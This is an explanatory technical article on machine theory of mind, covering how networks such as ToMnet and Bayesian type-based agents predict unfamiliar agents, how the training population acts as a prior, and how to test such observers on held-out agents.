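# How well learned models of other agents predict unfamiliar agents

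## What a learned model of another agent is, and when an agent counts as unfamiliar

A learned model of another agent is a program, usually a neural network, trained on records of many agents' behaviour to predict what one of them will do. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays games. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model more generally as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction of some property of the agent, such as its next action, its goal, or a broad class like "aggressive".

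Two earlier methods of predicting other agents required a person to decide beforehand what sort of agent to expect. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player of a repeated game predicts the other's next move from how often the other has made each move before. Bayesian inverse planning, which cognitive scientists developed later, assumes that an agent acts more or less rationally and infers the beliefs and desires that would explain its actions. A learned model's assumptions come instead from its training population, the set of agents it learned from. The designer no longer has to guess what other agents will be like, but the model's predictions depend on which agents were in that population.

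### The prediction task

Much of the research uses gridworlds, small mazes on a square grid, because the experimenter controls everything in them. For example, a maze might have 11 by 11 squares, a few walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and the episode ends when it steps onto an object. A second system, the observer, watches one episode in which the agent walks past a green object to reach a pink one. The observer then gets a new maze, with the walls and objects in different places, and has to assign a probability to each of the agent's five possible actions. If the route to the pink object starts with a move left, a good observer puts most of its probability on "left". The observer can't reuse the old route in the new maze, so the past episode is useful only as evidence about the agent.

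In *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), each agent had its own fixed rewards for the four objects, drawn from a distribution so skewed that one object usually mattered far more than the rest. Agents lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for bumping into a wall, and they computed their best routes exactly. In one variant, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 per move instead, so they took whatever object was nearest. The observer's predictions from a single past episode therefore depended on how far the agent had walked. If the agent had made a long detour to the orange object, the observer predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next maze. If the agent had taken a short walk to the green object, the observer predicted that it would again take something close by.

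Training repeats the exercise with many agents. Each time, the training algorithm adjusts the network to lower its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the action the agent took. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about agents it has not yet observed. In the maze experiments, training took two million batches of sixteen examples. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that an infant who learned to infer goals this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months.

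### ToMnet

The network in those experiments, ToMnet, is named after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Its three parts are trained together.

The character net reads the agent's past episodes. It turns each episode $\tau_j$ into a vector and adds the vectors up:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j)$$

The sum, $e_{\text{char}}$, is an embedding, a list of two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment, that summarizes the network's observations of this agent. The mental state net takes $e_{\text{char}}$ and the current episode so far and produces a second embedding, $e_{\text{mental}}$, which represents the agent's temporary state, such as what it has already come across in this maze. The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state $x_t$ of the maze and outputs the action probabilities $\hat{\pi}(a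 \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$. It also predicts which object the agent will end on and which squares it will occupy along the way.

Because the character embedding is a sum over episodes, it does not depend on their order. Four episodes in which an agent steadily improves give the same embedding as those four in reverse, so the embedding cannot represent that an agent is learning from one episode to the next. This did not matter for Rabinowitz and colleagues, whose agents carried nothing over between episodes.

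The network's weights stay the same for every agent. They encode what the training agents had in common, and Rabinowitz and colleagues compare them to a prior, the prediction made before seeing the agent act. The embedding, which differs for each agent, corresponds to the posterior, the prediction after some evidence. Even with no past episodes of an agent, ToMnet beat chance in the mazes. It predicted that the agent would move out of a corner or take the only object within reach.

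The training population shapes the posterior as well as the prior, because the weights also determine how the observer turns behaviour into an embedding. If the training agents differed only in their favourite object, the observer learns to treat every detour as evidence about favourites. It will probably do the same with an agent that took a longer route because it could not see the shorter one. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) proposes that when a machine has no evidence about a new agent, it should instead start by simulating that agent with its own reasoning, as children seem to. This should work better the more the agent resembles the machine.

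Another drawback of ToMnet's embeddings is that no number in them is guaranteed to correspond to a belief or a desire. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Their observer watches simulated pedestrians who walk among 24 places in six categories. It outputs estimates of what a pedestrian prefers and which places the pedestrian believes are open, and it predicts the destination from those estimates and the path so far. A user can mark a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs and see how the forecast changes. But the designer has to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance, and the observer cannot learn one that is missing from the list.

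### Explicit observers and ego agents

ToMnet and its descendant that watches pedestrians are explicit observers, which output predictions we can check against what the agent did. An ego agent has to choose its own actions in a world it shares with the other agent, and it may model that agent without ever outputting a prediction. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling. They see a possible advantage in merging the model with the planning, while an explicit model is easier to inspect and can be used by several planners.

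*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) gives an early neural example. Its network condensed the opponent's observed moves into a hidden vector and used that vector to estimate the value of the ego agent's moves. Predicting the opponent's action was optional. In a simple soccer game on a grid, adding this prediction raised the average reward of one version from 0.660 to 0.672 and lowered that of another from 0.675 to 0.664, so the ego agent evidently did not need it.

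The best evidence on whether such a network contains a model of the other agent comes from *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025). They trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step, to play Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. The agent was rewarded only for the task. Its partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and it could tell its partner which job to do. After training, the researchers used simple linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as it went on. When the agent could not assign its partner's job, its hidden state held much less information about the partner,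 even less than that of an agent that had only ever met one partner. An implicit model seems to hold the information that was useful for the task, and builders can't count on it to hold more.

In a sequence model, the recent history in the network's input can serve the same purpose. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma without telling them whom they were playing. The agents had to work out the co-player's strategy from the rounds so far, with no change to their weights during the game, which is called in-context adaptation.

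Some ego agents also make explicit predictions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes one with a separate network that estimates whether the partner has each of several predefined intentions, such as picking up an onion. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another that is trained to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates the partner.

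Evidence about unfamiliar agents comes from both observers and ego agents. An observer's score measures its predictions, while an ego agent's score usually measures task performance, such as soups delivered in Overcooked or points won. If an ego agent's score falls with an unfamiliar partner, the agent may have predicted the partner's behavior badly, or predicted it well and responded poorly. Much of the research still studies ego agents. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked alone.

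### New agents and unfamiliar agents

Researchers normally test on held-out agents, meaning agents kept out of training. How hard the test is depends on where those agents come from. The richest population in the ToMnet paper had three species, families of agents that share a design and differ in individual parameters. One was blind, one saw the 5-by-5 area around it but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. For each species, the researchers used ten neural networks to train the observer and ten more, from other random seeds, to test it. Swapping the colours of the objects turned each network into four agents. Each test agent was therefore new to the observer, which had trained on many others of the same species.

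Agents like these are merely new: further draws from the training population. An unfamiliar agent is one whose behaviour the training population made improbable or did not contain. This can be put more exactly. Let $P_A(\tau)$ be the probability that agent $A$ produces the behaviour $\tau$ in a given situation, and let $P_{\text{train}}(\tau)$ be the average of that probability over the training population. The quantity

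$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_A}\left[\ln P_A(\tau) - \ln P_{\text{train}}(\tau)\right]$$

is the extra log loss, in nats, of an ideal observer that has only the training population to go on, compared with a forecaster who knows $A$'s policy. If $A$ behaves exactly like one of $N$ equally common training agents, the extra loss is at most $\ln N$. For 120 agents that is 4.8 nats in total, however long the observer goes on watching. With an unfamiliar agent the loss can keep mounting, and it is infinite if $A$ does something that no training agent ever would.

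Under this definition, unfamiliarity is a matter of degree and depends on the situation. An agent with very unusual preferences is easy to predict in a maze with one reachable object, provided it wants that object. An agent can also be unfamiliar even if it shares a design with familiar ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 33 networks of each kind and kept the 20 with the highest returns. A discarded network would have had the same architecture and rewards as the test agents, but might still have behaved in ways the observer had little reason to expect.

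Some tests mix the two cases. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained with partners who needed 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions and tested with partners who needed 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. The values 2 and 3 occur in both sets, 8 lies between two training values, and only 0 and 10 fall outside the training range.

### How agents differ

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on cooperating with unfamiliar agents without prior coordination. It lists goals, perception and action capabilities among the attributes of a teammate. Two more attributes matter for prediction: how the agent acquired its behaviour and whether that behaviour changes.

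The simplest way for an agent to be unfamiliar is to have different goals from the agents seen in training, such as wanting another object or putting defence before attack. How much worse an ego agent does against an unfamiliar opponent can depend heavily on which opponent it trained against. In the soccer game of He and colleagues, an ego agent trained only against a defensive opponent averaged a reward of −0.272 against an attacking one, while an agent trained against attackers averaged 0.897. Against a defensive opponent, the agent trained on attackers did almost as well as the one trained on defenders, averaging 0.480 compared with 0.504.

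An agent's abilities include skill, perception and planning, and these can be hard to separate from its goals. A blind agent may have a favourite object, but its movements do not show which, and ToMnet's embedding for such an agent fell back to the prior. Agents also plan differently. Some compute the best route, while the sighted agents without memory followed walls, some keeping to the left and others to the right. The researchers discovered this split only when ToMnet's embeddings formed two clusters.

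Training method matters even when agents have the same goals and abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained a population of Overcooked agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. In the same position, holding an onion beneath a pot, some of these agents preferred to step left and others to go for the pot. Research on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without further training, therefore tests an agent with partners from a separately trained population. People differ even more from the agents seen in training, because their habits don't come from such an algorithm.

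Finally, the other agent may learn during the interaction. Albrecht and Stone contrast an agent that reacts only to its latest observation with one that builds models of other agents and uses them to choose its actions. Past behaviour predicts the second kind less well, because its next action depends partly on what it has just learned about the ego agent. He et al. give the example of players who hide their strategy early in a game and turn defensive once they lead.

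### When the situation changes instead

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use, can also come from a change in the surroundings while the other agent stays the same. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of a new partner from those of a new layout in a game where both players must meet at one of two goal squares. Ego agents trained on one fixed layout failed when the goals moved. An ego agent trained by playing with itself on many layouts, the method of *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), coped with new goal squares but did worse with a new partner. When both partner and layout were new, it scored about half as much as an ego agent trained with varied partners on varied layouts.

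The ego agent's own behaviour can also cause a shift. Recorded traffic shows how drivers behaved around the car that made the recording. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) notes that a manoeuvre may be common in these logs but rarely occur together with the movements the planner assumes for the surrounding cars, and calls this mismatch interaction distribution shift. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) describe a loop in which an engineer measures a predictor's errors and sets the robot's safety margin to match, but the other agents then respond to the more cautious robot, so the measured errors no longer apply. This can happen even if the other agents' policies stay the same, because the robot's new behaviour elicits responses that the data did not cover.

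Builders of tutoring systems, self-driving cars and household robots need predictions that hold up under such changes, because the people who use or encounter these systems are nearly all unfamiliar to them. The same need now arises with language-model agents. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether these agents can work with partners when they share neither training nor an agreed protocol.

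## How the training population sets what the model expects of a stranger

Nobody wrote Bayes' rule into ToMnet, yet its weights come to act as a prior and its embedding as a posterior. The reason is the training loss. Suppose that training picks an agent $A$ at random from the population, shows the observer some of its behaviour $h$, and scores the observer's prediction of the next action by log loss. Several agents could have produced the same $h$, and the observer has to give one prediction that covers them all. The lowest average loss comes from giving each action $a$ the frequency with which it follows $h$ in the training data:

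$$q^*(a \mid h) = \sum_A P(A \mid h)\,\pi_A(a \mid h), \qquad P(A \mid h) = \frac{P(A)\,P_A(h)}{\sum_B P(B)\,P_B(h)}$$

$P(A)$ is agent $A$'s share of the training population, $P_A(h)$ is the probability that it behaves as in $h$, and $\pi_A$ is its policy. The equation on the right is Bayes' rule with the training population as the prior. An observer with the lowest possible training loss therefore predicts like a Bayesian who treats every new agent as another draw from that population.

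A real network can depart from this ideal if it is too small, or its training stops too early, to reach the lowest loss. It can also do so when it is given behaviour that no training agent could produce. Such an $h$ never occurs in training, so the loss does not constrain the prediction, and the formula divides zero by zero.

### Random agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues first tested the Bayesian account on agents that ignore the maze and choose among five actions with fixed probabilities. They drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, $\alpha$, determines how evenly an agent's probabilities tend to be spread across the actions. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one agent almost always moves left and another almost always moves up. With $\alpha = 3$, most agents use all five actions fairly often.

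Each value of $\alpha$ defined a species. For each species, the researchers sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them. Each ToMnet received zero to ten of an agent's past episodes, each cut to a single action, and predicted that agent's first action in a new maze.

For such agents the Bayesian prediction has a simple form. If the agent has taken action $a$ on $n_a$ of $N$ occasions, the probability that it takes $a$ next is

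$$\frac{\alpha + n_a}{5\alpha + N}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ acts like a count of imaginary earlier observations of each action. An observer with $\alpha = 3$ starts as if it had seen each of the five actions three times, while one with $\alpha = 0.01$ starts as if it had seen a twentieth of an action in total. ToMnet learned to approximate these predictions. Its two-number embeddings sorted agents by their most frequent action, as expected, because the formula depends only on the action counts.

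The researchers then tested each observer on agents from the other species. Observers trained on a species predicted new agents of that species better than observers trained on another species did, so each had learned a prior suited to its training agents.

We can use the formula to calculate how much the wrong prior increases an ideal observer's log loss. After seeing one action, the observer predicts the same action next with probability $(\alpha+1)/(5\alpha+1)$, which is 0.96 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.25 for $\alpha = 3$. The other four actions share the rest equally. The table gives the expected log loss in nats, calculated for these ideal observers and not measured on ToMnet.

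| Observer's training population | Tested on $\alpha = 0.01$ | Tested on $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.01$ only | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| $\alpha = 3$ only | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Half of each | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| None (uniform guessing) | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The loss of 3.50 comes almost entirely from cases where the agent doesn't repeat its first action. An agent from the $\alpha = 3$ species repeats it only a quarter of the time. When it doesn't, the observer trained on near-deterministic agents has given the action that occurs a probability of just 0.0095, for a loss of 4.65 nats. This observer would have done much better by ignoring the agent and guessing. An observer trained on the $\alpha = 3$ species and tested on near-deterministic agents has a loss of only 1.40, which is still better than guessing, though it fails to use most of the available information.

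The $\alpha = 3$ observer's caution makes it slow to learn, though. It would have to see an agent move left 105 times in a row before it gave "left" a probability of 90%. The $\alpha = 0.01$ observer does so after one move, and with a more erratic agent its estimates soon follow the observed frequencies. But after ten observations it still gives each action it hasn't seen a probability of about one in a thousand, so it predicts badly if the agent then takes one of them.

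Training on both species is the obvious remedy, and Rabinowitz and colleagues found that a ToMnet trained on the mixture learned to expect two kinds of agent. In the calculation, the ideal mixture observer averages 1.22 nats over equal numbers of both species, against 1.50 and 1.86 for the two specialists. But on each species it does worse than the specialist trained on that species, and on the $\alpha = 3$ species it is still worse than guessing. One action gives no evidence about the species, because every first action is equally likely under both, so the observer's predicted probability of a repeat is the average of 0.96 and 0.25.

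The disadvantage of training on a broad population shrinks quickly as the observer sees more of a stranger's actions. After five identical actions, the mixture observer assigns a 99% probability to the near-deterministic species. If the second action differs from the first, it assigns 95% to the $\alpha = 3$ species. A broad population therefore hurts predictions most when the observer has seen few of the stranger's actions.

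ToMnet's cross-species test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar agents than it looks. The observers in that test had seen only one past action, and a single action, such as a step to the left, is a familiar input whichever species the observer trained on. The species differ only in what they are likely to do next. The test shows that an observer applies its prior to unfamiliar agents, but not how it would handle a history unlike any in its training.

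### When no hypothesis fits

Even if an observer starts with the wrong $\alpha$, its predictions approach the agent's true action frequencies with enough observations, because the Dirichlet distribution gives some weight to the neighbourhood of every possible list of action probabilities. Misspecification is worse because no number of observations leads to the right predictions.

An agent that always alternates between left and right is perfectly predictable to anyone who notices the pattern. An observer that assumes fixed action probabilities sees equal numbers of left and right moves and converges on 50% for each. Its loss stays near $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per action, however long it watches. The loss is slightly above 0.69 because, whenever the counts are unequal, the formula assigns slightly more probability to the more frequent action, and the agent then takes the other. As the observer's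 posterior concentrates on 50%, it also becomes more certain that the agent acts like a fair coin, which is false.

In the random-agent experiment, each past episode held one action, and ToMnet's embedding ignored the order of episodes, so it could not have represented a pattern in the order of an agent's actions. A recurrent observer could keep the order, but if it trained only on agents with fixed action probabilities, the order would never have improved its predictions, and training would not have taught it to use the order.

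Fictitious play, which also relies on the frequencies of past moves, has the same flaw. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains that a player who has two actions and uses fictitious play is equivalent to a Bayesian whose prior covers only opponents who choose each action with a fixed probability. When two such players play matching pennies, where one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, though typically neither is randomizing. In some larger games, the moves follow cycles that an outside analyst would easily see but the players never detect.

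### What a prior must contain

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which this can't happen. Players meet in an infinitely repeated game and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. Roughly, if each player's beliefs give some probability to every event that can happen under the strategies the players actually chose, their predictions of future play become accurate in the long run.

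If the prior puts some weight $w > 0$ on the true strategy, the observer's total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the strategy by at most $-\ln w$. This generalizes the limit of $\ln N$ for an agent that behaves like one of $N$ training agents. A weight of one in a million adds at most 13.8 nats over the whole interaction. An agent therefore need not be common in the training population for the observer to learn to predict it, as long as it appears there.

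*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends the result to games whose state changes, such as a maze with moving players. The planning agent has a list of types, each a complete program for how the other agent might behave, and plans its actions around the types it considers likely. Its predictions become correct if the other agent has one fixed type and that type is on the list with positive prior probability.

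The ego agent may still never find out which type it faces. In one of their examples, two types cooperate as long as the ego agent does. Once the ego agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. After the switch, assuming either type lets the ego agent predict the rest of the game perfectly, so further play can't reveal which type it faces.

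The guarantee does not extend to an agent that keeps switching between types on the list. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the agent follows one of the two at random each round. Once the agent has played both actions, it has contradicted both types, and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues also examine a posterior that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This posterior handles the switching agent but can be wrong about a simpler one. If the list contains "always A" and "A or B with equal probability", and the agent always plays A, the additive posterior settles at two thirds for the first type and one third for the second.

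The posterior can't be used to tell that the true type is missing, because it only ranks the listed types against one another. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the alternating agent. The ego agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". The alternating agent's first move, left, rules out "always right", and its third, also left, rules out the other type. A designer could keep both types from being ruled out by allowing each a small chance of error. But each type predicts three of every six moves correctly, so the posterior would never settle on either.

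An ego agent can sometimes complete its task even when its hypothesised types are wrong. If the task is to choose the same action as the alternating agent, it succeeds by the second move, because both wrong types predict "right" for that move and the alternating agent does go right. But if its only hypothesis is "right, left, repeated", it chooses the wrong action every time, always expecting to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues prove that if such an ego agent and an ideal one that knows the true types move between equivalent states of the game with the same probabilities, both are exactly as likely to finish within any given time. A good task score therefore doesn't prove that the agent's model is correct. Checking the condition in the proof requires knowing the true types, so it is most useful for analysing a design in advance.

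An ego agent's prior can affect its payoffs long after its posterior is correct. Albrecht and colleagues ran experiments on 78 two-player games in which the ego agent had a list of ten possible types that always included the other player's true type. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds and usually within twenty, but its long-run payoffs still depended on the prior. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, which changed the course of the game. A passive observer's prior does not have this effect because the observer makes no moves.

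Nachbar gives a short proof that no prior can be broad enough to contain every agent. For any rule that predicts whether an opponent will play left or right, there is an opponent that plays left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. The rule loses at least 0.69 nats on every move against this opponent. Few agents will behave like this by accident, but an adversary with a copy of the observer could do it deliberately.

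Nachbar's main objection to Kalai and Lehrer concerns players who try to win while predicting each other. Suppose each player in repeated matching pennies believes the other will always play heads, always play tails or always toss a fair coin, and gives each possibility some weight. Either player could learn to predict any of these strategies. But the best plan against such an opponent is to watch the first round and then exploit what it reveals, which isn't one of the three strategies. Nachbar (1997) proves that in many repeated games, if beliefs are diverse in a certain neutral sense, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. Adding more complicated strategies to the beliefs makes the best plan more complicated too. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalizes the result.

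Prediction could fail in a similar way when two ego agents meet after training against the same population of simple partners, because each has learned to exploit or assist those partners and may now behave like none of them. Nachbar claims only that prediction can fail in such cases, not that it usually will. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every possible strategy. He shows that they can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. Nachbar's objection therefore looks more serious for competitive agents than for cooperative ones.

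### Whether trained networks follow the Bayesian ideal

A network can use its training population as a prior in two ways. It can memorize, predicting as if a new agent were one of the individuals it trained on, or generalize, predicting as if the agent were a fresh draw from the distribution those individuals came from. Memorizing gives the lowest training loss, but generalizing gives better predictions for held-out agents. With 1,000 random agents and five actions, the two priors hardly differ, but they can differ greatly when the training agents are few or complicated.

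Research on in-context learning in transformers has measured which of the two a network adopts. These experiments use small prediction problems called tasks, each of which corresponds to an agent. The examples in the network's input correspond to the agent's past behaviour. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of different tasks in training and tested a transformer on newly drawn ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how an output depended on an input, with some noise. The transformer saw up to sixteen input-output pairs and predicted the next output.

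With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing Bayesian and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalizing solution, which here is ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks brought the transformer closer to memorizing, while above the threshold it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. The transformer did well on new tasks only because it had not fully minimized its training loss. Larger networks needed more tasks to cross the threshold, and stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold.

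Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ran an experiment very similar to ToMnet's with random agents. They drew the contents of a set of urns from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 1$ and trained transformers on sequences of balls from those urns. Each urn is in effect an agent with fixed action probabilities. The transformers memorized when there were few urns and generalized when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they generalized first, then shifted to memorizing as training continued.

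Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a competition between fit and simplicity. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, they model the log odds of memorizing over generalizing as

$$\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\left[K_M(D)^b - K_G(D)^b\right]$$

$\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower the training loss is for memorizing than for generalizing, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing solutions. The constants $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network generalizes. That advantage counts for more as $N$ grows, so the network may eventually memorize. Wider networks memorized more. With the fitted constants, the model's predictions for the urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers' predictions.

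This account conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drift slowly towards memorizing even at high diversity, although the time needed to reach memorization grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks and might become infinite.

Work from 2026 helps reconcile the two. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds in the number of training tasks, with different causes. The first arises because memorizing takes longer with more tasks, while the general solution forms at about the same time regardless, so with enough tasks the network generalizes before it has memorized. The second probably reflects capacity, since a network can store and retrieve only so many separate tasks.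 Between the two thresholds, a network can generalize for a while and then lose the ability. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence mathematically for a model of documents that mix several topics, and finds that the generalizing period lengthens with the number of topics.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers the prior and posterior implicit in a transformer's predictions. With four or eight training tasks, the recovered prior matched those tasks. As the number of training tasks increased, the posterior moved from the memorizing solution towards the generalizing one. The same shift occurred in a version of the urn experiment.

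Training loss doesn't show whether a network will generalize. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell steadily regardless of the number of tasks. Test loss also fell when there were many tasks, but rose during training when there were few. For a model that predicts agents, this suggests testing on held-out agents throughout training and being wary of a larger network or a longer run if the training population is small.

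The new tasks in most of these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they correspond to new agents of a familiar kind. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an unfamiliar agent. Each task was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The transformers were trained only on points within a certain angle of a pole, then tested on the whole sphere. An ideal Bayesian whose prior is the training distribution cannot do well far outside the training region, because its estimate always stays inside that region.

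Transformers trained only on points within less than about 120 degrees of the pole failed outside that region in much the same way as the Bayesian predictor, although those trained on 45 degrees or more did somewhat better there. Transformers trained on regions wider than 120 degrees did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees. When given only a few examples of a task from their region, the narrowly trained networks beat ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method, but this advantage is lost with broader training.

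So networks can do better on unfamiliar cases than the Bayesian account allows, but the training in this experiment was very broad. By a simple calculation, the points within 120 degrees of a pole make up about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions, so the networks generalized fully to the rest of the sphere only after training on nearly all of it. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also proves that diverse training can allow generalization to tasks that had zero probability in training. In its analysis, the network first learns the structure the tasks share.

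Shared structure probably matters for agents too. All the tasks in the sphere experiment were linear functions, so a network that had learned to fit linear functions in general could handle a new direction. Similarly, an observer may be able to predict an agent that wants an object no training agent wanted, if the agent pursues it in a familiar way. The alternating agent is different, because an observer trained on agents with fixed probabilities has never had to learn that an action can depend on the previous one.

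## How to test a model on agents it has not met

An observer that has learned its training population well will also predict new members of that population well. A low loss on held-out agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how those agents differ from the ones in training. Before running a test, the builder should write down which difference will matter in use. For example, if a delivery robot learned from simulated pedestrians and will share pavements with real ones, testing it on new simulated pedestrians won't show how well it predicts real ones, however many are used.

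Because the situation may change along with the agent, it is best to vary each separately before combining them, as Zhang and colleagues did with partners and layouts. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran one test in which only the situation was new. In some of their mazes, objects could swap places out of an agent's sight, and the agent would keep heading for where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet predicted this even when its training mazes had never contained a swap. The agents belonged to a species in ToMnet's training data, so this is evidence about new events and not about unfamiliar agents.

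### Choosing the held-out agents

The table lists the usual ways to hold agents out, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Held-out agents | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Networks with the same design and rewards as the training agents, trained from other starting weights | The observer has not merely memorized individuals |
| New parameters | A partner who needs ten steps between actions, after training partners who needed one to nine | The observer can extend a difference it already knows |
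| New species | A blind agent, when every training agent could see | The observer can predict an agent of another design |
| Another training method | Hand-written programs, when every training agent learned by trial and error | The observer does not depend on the habits of one algorithm |
| People | Human players | The observer can predict people like the participants |

This order is only a rule of thumb. A partner whose speed lies between two training speeds may be easier to predict than a new seed of a complicated network, and a simple hand-written program may be easier than either. With simulated agents, the builder can measure the difficulty. Let the held-out agent $A$ act, and at each step look up the probability that $A$ and each training agent $i$ would give to $A$'s action $a$ after the same history $h$. Then

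$$d(A) = \min_i \; \mathbb{E}_{(h,a) \sim P_A}\left[\ln \pi_A(a \mid h) - \ln \pi_i(a \mid h)\right]$$

is the extra log loss per action of someone who predicts $A$ by copying the most similar training agent. (If the policies are nearly deterministic, each needs a small probability of error first, or one mismatch makes the result infinite.) When $d(A)$ is close to zero, $A$ is a near-duplicate, and predicting it well requires only finding the right match among known agents. A large $d(A)$ doesn't guarantee a hard test, since the observer may have learned to interpolate between training agents.

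Related agents have to stay on the same side of the split. This applies to saved versions of one network from different points in its training and to several sessions with the same person. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this correctly by dividing their networks before making colour-swapped versions of them. The builder also needs a third group of agents for choosing settings such as network size, because every change made after seeing a test score fits the model a little more closely to the test agents.

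### Observations, measures and baselines

A score depends heavily on how much of the agent's behaviour the observer has already seen. In ToMnet's test on trained networks, the observer received four complete past episodes of each agent, plus the current episode up to a random step, so the loss applies to an observer with that much evidence. For a car that meets another driver once, the loss with no past episodes matters more. The simplest remedy is to report the loss after different numbers of past episodes, such as zero, one, four and sixteen, and to give every competing method the same number of episodes in each comparison.

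Log loss is the natural measure for an observer that outputs probabilities, but its lowest possible value differs between agents. If an agent chooses evenly between two actions, any forecaster's average loss is at least 0.69 nats per action, while the loss can be zero for an agent that always does the same thing. If the held-out agents are more erratic than the training agents, even a perfect observer will show a seen-unseen gap. When the agents' true policies are available, the builder can subtract the loss of a forecaster that knows them. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Rabinowitz and colleagues reported for their random agents.

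KL divergence and log loss can both depend mostly on a few actions to which the observer gave almost no probability. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded, to measure how much an object swap changed an agent's behaviour. For unfamiliar agents, these rare, large errors are worth knowing about, so it seems better to keep log loss and add a bounded measure such as accuracy than to replace it.

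A loss also needs reference points. Uniform guessing among five actions gives a loss of 1.61 nats. An observer given the maze but no history of the agent is a tougher baseline, because it has already learned what the training agents have in common. An observer trained on the held-out species gives an estimate of how much better the predictions could have been.

### ToMnet's test on trained networks

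The richest ToMnet experiment used 120 training agents and 120 test agents from the same three species. Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. They also shuffled the embeddings, so that the prediction net received one computed from another agent in the same batch. The table gives the log loss for predicting the next action. Both columns use new episodes, but only the second uses new agents.

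| Version of ToMnet | Training agents | Test agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither character net nor mental state net | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Character net only | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mental state net only | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 |
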